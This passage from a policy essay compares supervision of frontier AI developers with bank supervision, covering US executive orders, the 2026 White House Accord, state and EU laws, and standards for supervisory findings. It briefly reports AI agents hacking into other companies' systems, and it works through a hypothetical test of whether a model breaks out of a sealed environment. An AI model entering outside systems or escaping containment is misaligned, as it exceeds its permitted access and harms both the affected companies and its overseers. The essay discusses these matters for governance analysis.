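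They also compare banks with drug makers. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. They think AI developers are more like banks, because a thief might steal a developer's algorithms or an employee might sabotage its safety systems, and rules about individual models would cover neither risk. A developer might also split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, so they point to the common control tests in banking law, which treat linked companies as one. They mention possible duties, such as appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board and hiring independent safety auditors, but do not endorse any particular set.

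Congress could write a threshold like theirs into a statute and rarely need to change it. Wills's proposal depends more on officials' discretion, and a new government can change how they use it faster than it can change the law. He also plans for supervision to start gently and tighten later, so outsiders could not easily tell whether supervisors were gentle because they had found nothing alarming or because their superiors had told them not to look.

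### What Washington has tried since 2023

In 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). In October 2023 he signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* explains that the order introduced reporting requirements for developers of models trained with more computing power than any before. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement with their developers.

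Federal agencies reported in July 2024 that they had completed on schedule every action the executive order on AI required by then, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. AGORA, a database of AI policies, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required developers to report regularly, but it had not finished the rule by the time Trump revoked the order.

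In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also had to guard against foreign rules that might burden US companies. The center could still test models if their developers agreed, so some of the institute's original work continued under the new administration.

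Trump moved back towards oversight on 2 June 2026, when he signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, if the developer agrees. A draft from May reportedly allowed 90 days, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The firm adds that the government will keep its benchmarks for the models' hacking abilities classified. Less than two weeks before the signing, Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar order because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead (Fortune, 2026). The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as the news site NOTUS reported.

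*New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls Trump's AI executive order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, sees some continuity with Biden-era voluntary commitments. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

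On 29 September, Trump and leading technology executives signed the White House Accord, after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked into other companies' systems. The companies promised internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes Trump comparing the agreement to a constitution. It has no legal force, and its signatories described it more mildly as "morally binding", according to the headline of Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, used the phrase "police yourselves" to sum up part of the accord's message to the companies.

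The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to some. By 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies promised only that they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

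The task force that agreed these dates is also temporary. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has commissioned a study of three areas of risk, one of which is control of AI models and accountability for them.

The federal government may already be using more power than these documents give it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants a federal AI law, says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, developers cannot know what would satisfy the government, and a new president could use the same power for other purposes without announcing any change.

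None of these federal steps needed a vote in Congress, so each was as easy to reverse as a Fed memo. But the party in power does not explain all of them, because the same administration that revoked Biden's order later built part of a replacement. It seems to have reacted to what the models could do and to the hacking incidents, much as bank supervisors reacted to the failures of March 2023. This is an inference from the timing, but the administration also faced a November election and polls showing that most people were worried about AI.

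### California, New York and the European Union

A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. New York has passed a law that imposes similar duties and places an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and so already has experience examining companies.

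These laws mostly hold developers to standards they write themselves. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. A developer that finds its published framework inconvenient may be able to replace it with a less demanding one.

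A new president cannot repeal a state law, but the federal government can challenge or override it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a December 2025 order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI rules. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in June two House members, one from each party, had a draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework. A national law with strong duties would be harder to reverse than anything the federal government has tried so far, but a weak one that overrode the states would remove the main US check on lenient federal supervision.

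The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. American elections do not directly affect these powers. But the EU has also loosened its law. In July it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

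| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | A president's signature |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed, with a new task, in June 2025 | A decision by the Commerce Department |
| Trump's order on testing before release, June 2026 | In force, voluntary for developers | A president's signature |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Signed; first deadlines on 31 December | A company's decision to stop complying |
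| California and New York laws | Enacted | The state's legislature, Congress or a court |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | In use since August 2026 | New EU legislation |

### Which lessons from banking carry over?

The difference between rules and memos matters at least as much for AI as for banks. Wills's proposal starts from a statute, which would be hard to repeal and, for the same reason, hard to pass. If Congress passed one, the law could specify the parts that will not date quickly, such as which companies it covers, supervisors' right of access, and companies' duty to answer serious findings in writing. The agency could set the technical tests in guidance and revise them often. Bank supervisors have at times done nearly the reverse, keeping detailed standards for years while changing how seriously examiners took them.

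Legal protection from dismissal probably would not extend to the head of an AI agency. The agency would write binding rules and bring cases against companies, so the reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter* would probably apply to it. The Fed's exception is based on its role in monetary policy, and AI supervision has no similar function. A fixed term for the agency's head would therefore give little protection, though no court has yet considered such an agency. Congress could give the job to the Fed, but the Supreme Court has left open whether the Fed may take on such powers. The present task force has even less protection, since the president can dismiss its chair, the director of national intelligence, at will.

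Overlapping supervisors could make up for some of this. US bank supervision has many layers because each crisis and political compromise added another, according to the IMF's *The Discretion Dilemma* (2025). Nobody designed this arrangement, but it slows down a new administration. The essay on continuous supervision repeats Wills's suggestion of dividing responsibility among several agencies, so that an industry cannot easily win over all of them. Overlap can also cause delays, as in the Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) case, where officials in several offices spent months reviewing a document that the bank never received. An AI regime could reduce such delays by letting each supervisor act alone, as California and the European Commission already can.

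A bank can also escape a strict supervisor by changing its charter. A leading AI developer would find it harder to escape, because it would have to give up California or the whole European market. Under the Accord, however, each company chooses its own auditor, which gives auditors who want the work an incentive to be lenient.

Supervisory staff would be easier to protect than in banking in some ways and harder in others. Assigning 20 supervisors to each of five developers would take only 100 people, far fewer than the Fed employs to supervise banks. But a new government could quickly ruin such a small group, even without dismissing anyone. When the regulator for one thrift district moved to Dallas in 1983, 37 resignations were enough to do that kind of damage. AI companies also pay far more than the government does. Wills hopes that the chance to serve the public and make real decisions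 will still attract good people. The safeguards he lists include moving supervisors between companies at least every five years and making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised. With so few companies, that waiting period would rule out many of the jobs that use an examiner's skills, and some good candidates would refuse to become supervisors.

Financial supervisors usually charge fees to the firms they examine, so Congress cannot cut off their money through the annual budget. The same arrangement would help an AI supervisor. But if only five or six companies paid fees, each would provide a large share of the supervisor's budget and might expect some influence in return.

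Automatic triggers are the hardest part of bank supervision to apply to AI developers. Prompt corrective action works, as far as it does, because everyone can calculate a capital ratio. The essay on continuous supervision notes that the nuclear industry also has an accepted measure, the estimated frequency of reactor core damage, while nobody agrees on how to measure the safety of an AI model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if discovering a dangerous ability brought a developer under regulation, the developer would have a reason not to look for it.

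Triggers for AI would therefore work better if they were events that a developer cannot avoid by testing less, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission, a missed deadline for a required test, or an auditor's resignation. The consequence could be modest, such as an outside investigation within 60 days and a published summary. No government has tried this with AI developers, so this suggestion is based on the experience of banks.

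### Where the comparison with banks fails

Bank supervisors protect public money. In a law journal article, Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe supervision as a way of sharing risk, in which bankers manage the everyday risks and the government inevitably bears the rest. Deposit insurance makes the government's share visible, because a bank failure causes a loss to the insurance fund, and a large loss triggers an inspector general's review. No fund pays for harm caused by AI models. A government could overlook a serious failure at a developer without seeing any cost in its own accounts, and no law would require a federal inspector to investigate what supervisors had missed.

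Supervision of AI developers would cover only a few companies, which makes it politically different from bank supervision. The Fed can publish the total number of findings at 41 large firms without exposing any of them, but a total for five developers would reveal a good deal about each. Five companies are also too few for the comparisons that economists used to measure the effect of bank supervision. Each company also has more political weight when there are so few. The Straits Times reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The gift does not show that OpenAI received easier treatment, but the next administration might suspect that it did and be tempted to compensate with stricter treatment.

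On the other hand, a supervisor with only five companies could give them all the same test in the same month. The 2009 bank stress tests were useful because they tested banks this way, and doing the same with AI developers would also make it harder to single one out.

Supervisors of AI developers would also have few past failures to learn from. Thousands of US banks have failed since the 1920s, so bank examiners have some idea which weaknesses come before losses, even if they disagree about weak paperwork. AI developers have reported agents that hacked other systems, but nobody has a long series of cases connecting poor controls at a developer to later harm. Examiners therefore do not yet have the knowledge to apply a rule that requires them to estimate the probability of harm.

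AI also changes much faster than banking. When Biden signed his order in October 2023, the leading developers were mainly known for chatbots. Less than three years later, two of them reported that their agents had broken into other companies' computers. An AI examiner returning after one presidential term might recognise much less of the business than a bank examiner would. The test that mattered most when a president took office could be useless before the next election.

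Supervisors' access, staff and duty to respond should survive a change of government, but the particular tests they use need not. Developers might release several new models in the time it takes to replace a formal rule, so a fixed list of tests would be designed for older models.

### One undocumented safety test

Suppose a developer wants its newest model to work unattended on the company's own computers. Engineers first test the model 200 times in a sealed environment to see whether it will break out. They report that it never did, and managers approve the plan. Later an examiner asks for the records, but nobody can find the instructions the engineers gave the model, or say which version they tested or what they would have counted as breaking out.

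If an examiner can issue a finding for weak process alone, the examiner can order the developer to repeat the test by a certain date and keep proper records. The examiner has to show only that managers relied on a test that nobody can check.

If the finding requires likely material harm, the examiner has to estimate how often the model would break out and what damage it would do. Even 200 sound tests would leave a lot of doubt, because a model that breaks out in 1.5% of attempts has about a 5% chance of passing 200 independent tests in a row (0.985^200 ≈ 0.049). If that model did 1,000 similar tasks a day, it would break out about 15 times a day. But a model that never breaks out would also pass all 200 tests, so the examiner cannot say that harm is likely. Without the records, the examiner cannot rely on the tests at all.

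Under a threshold like the Fed's, the examiner would probably issue no more than an observation about the missing records. The OCC and FDIC's wording would give the examiner a better chance of issuing an MRA, because it covers harm that "could reasonably be expected". Agents from other developers have already hacked outside systems, so the examiner could argue that this harm is foreseeable.

| What the examiner can show | If weak process is enough | If harm must be likely |
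|---|---|---|
| The records are missing | Order to repeat and document the test | Comment that the developer may ignore |
| A repeat test produces one break-out in 200 | Order to find and fix the cause | Order possible if the examiner can show what damage the model could do |
| The model has entered an outside company's system | Order, and probably a penalty | Order, once the harm has happened |

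If a bank's interest-rate models were badly documented, an examiner could still calculate the loss from the bank's bonds and their market prices. An examiner of an AI developer has no balance sheet that shows the danger. Test records are a large part of the evidence, so a rule that treats them as mere paperwork would leave the examiner unable to show that harm is likely.

Until someone observes the harm, the weak-process standard is safer. Repeating 200 tests costs a large developer little. If supervisors wait for proof, it may come from an accident that hurts people who never dealt with the company. This argument rests on weighing the expense of testing against the damage from an accident, since no study has shown that developers with poor records cause more harm.

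A process standard can also bury serious risks under minor findings, as bankers describe. An AI supervisor could avoid some of this by ordering fixes only to the tests and records that managers relied on when deciding to train, use or release a model, and not to something like an untidy training manual.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses how specific such requirements should be. A principle might require frontier AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule would state exactly what a developer must do. The paper favours starting mainly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules as regulators learn more. For the missing records, though, regulators could already set a simple rule that a new administration could not easily reinterpret: developers must keep the instructions, the model version and the scoring method for every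 test that supports a release.

Officials could abuse either standard. The process standard is easier to use against a political enemy, because every developer has gaps in its records and an official can always find something to criticise, much as examiners could once ask a bank about the reputation of a payday lender. An official who wants to protect a friendly company would find the harm standard more useful, because the official can keep asking for more proof, and courts rarely review a decision not to issue a finding. A hostile official could also use the harm standard. When nobody can measure a danger, it is easy to claim that a disliked company's model is catastrophically risky, and hard for the company to disprove it.

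An appeals panel could at least check whether a record is missing. If supervisors had to ask every developer the same question at once, an official would also find it harder to pursue one company over a gap its rivals shared. With those two limits, the process standard looks no easier to abuse than the harm standard.

### The case for looser arrangements

*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. There is a good argument for this flexibility. If Congress had written a limit on computing power into law in 2023, o1-mini would probably have escaped it a year later. The June order and the Accord took only months, and companies that would have fought a statute signed the Accord willingly. But because the Accord is voluntary, a company can leave it, and is most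 likely to want to when a safety measure would delay a valuable product.

Private auditors are another possibility. Besides his work with Ramakrishnan, Ball has proposed that governments license private bodies to oversee developers, with few rules about how they do it. A LessWrong post about the plan, *Liability for misuse of models*, says he sees it as temporary, until there is more evidence about the risks. Private auditors can pay higher salaries than a government agency, and they do not change after an election. But they would still depend on the government for licences, which an administration could threaten to withdraw, and on developers for fees.

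The Accord's auditors have no such licence to lose. The government could make them more independent by assigning them to companies, or by having its own staff repeat a sample of their tests. The staff would have to do this far more often than the Fed reviews banks' internal auditors, which is roughly once every three years.

Others want no supervisor at all, and Wills takes part of their case seriously. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, where that goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. A sceptic could answer that criminal law and lawsuits have not yet been given enough chance to work. Trump's June order, for example, tells the attorney general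 to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The sceptic could also point to the risk of political control. Hundreds of millions of people get information from a few companies' models, and an official who can delay a model's release has power over those companies. Banks have faced pressure from one side to drop lawful customers and from the other to explain why they dropped them. Someone who expects AI developers to face similar pressure might reasonably accept only narrow duties, such as reporting incidents, that courts can enforce without much help from an agency.

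However, prosecutions and lawsuits mostly begin after someone has been harmed, and it may be hard to prove which model caused the harm. A country without supervisors would also have to recruit them in a hurry after a serious accident, and would find few experienced people outside the developers.
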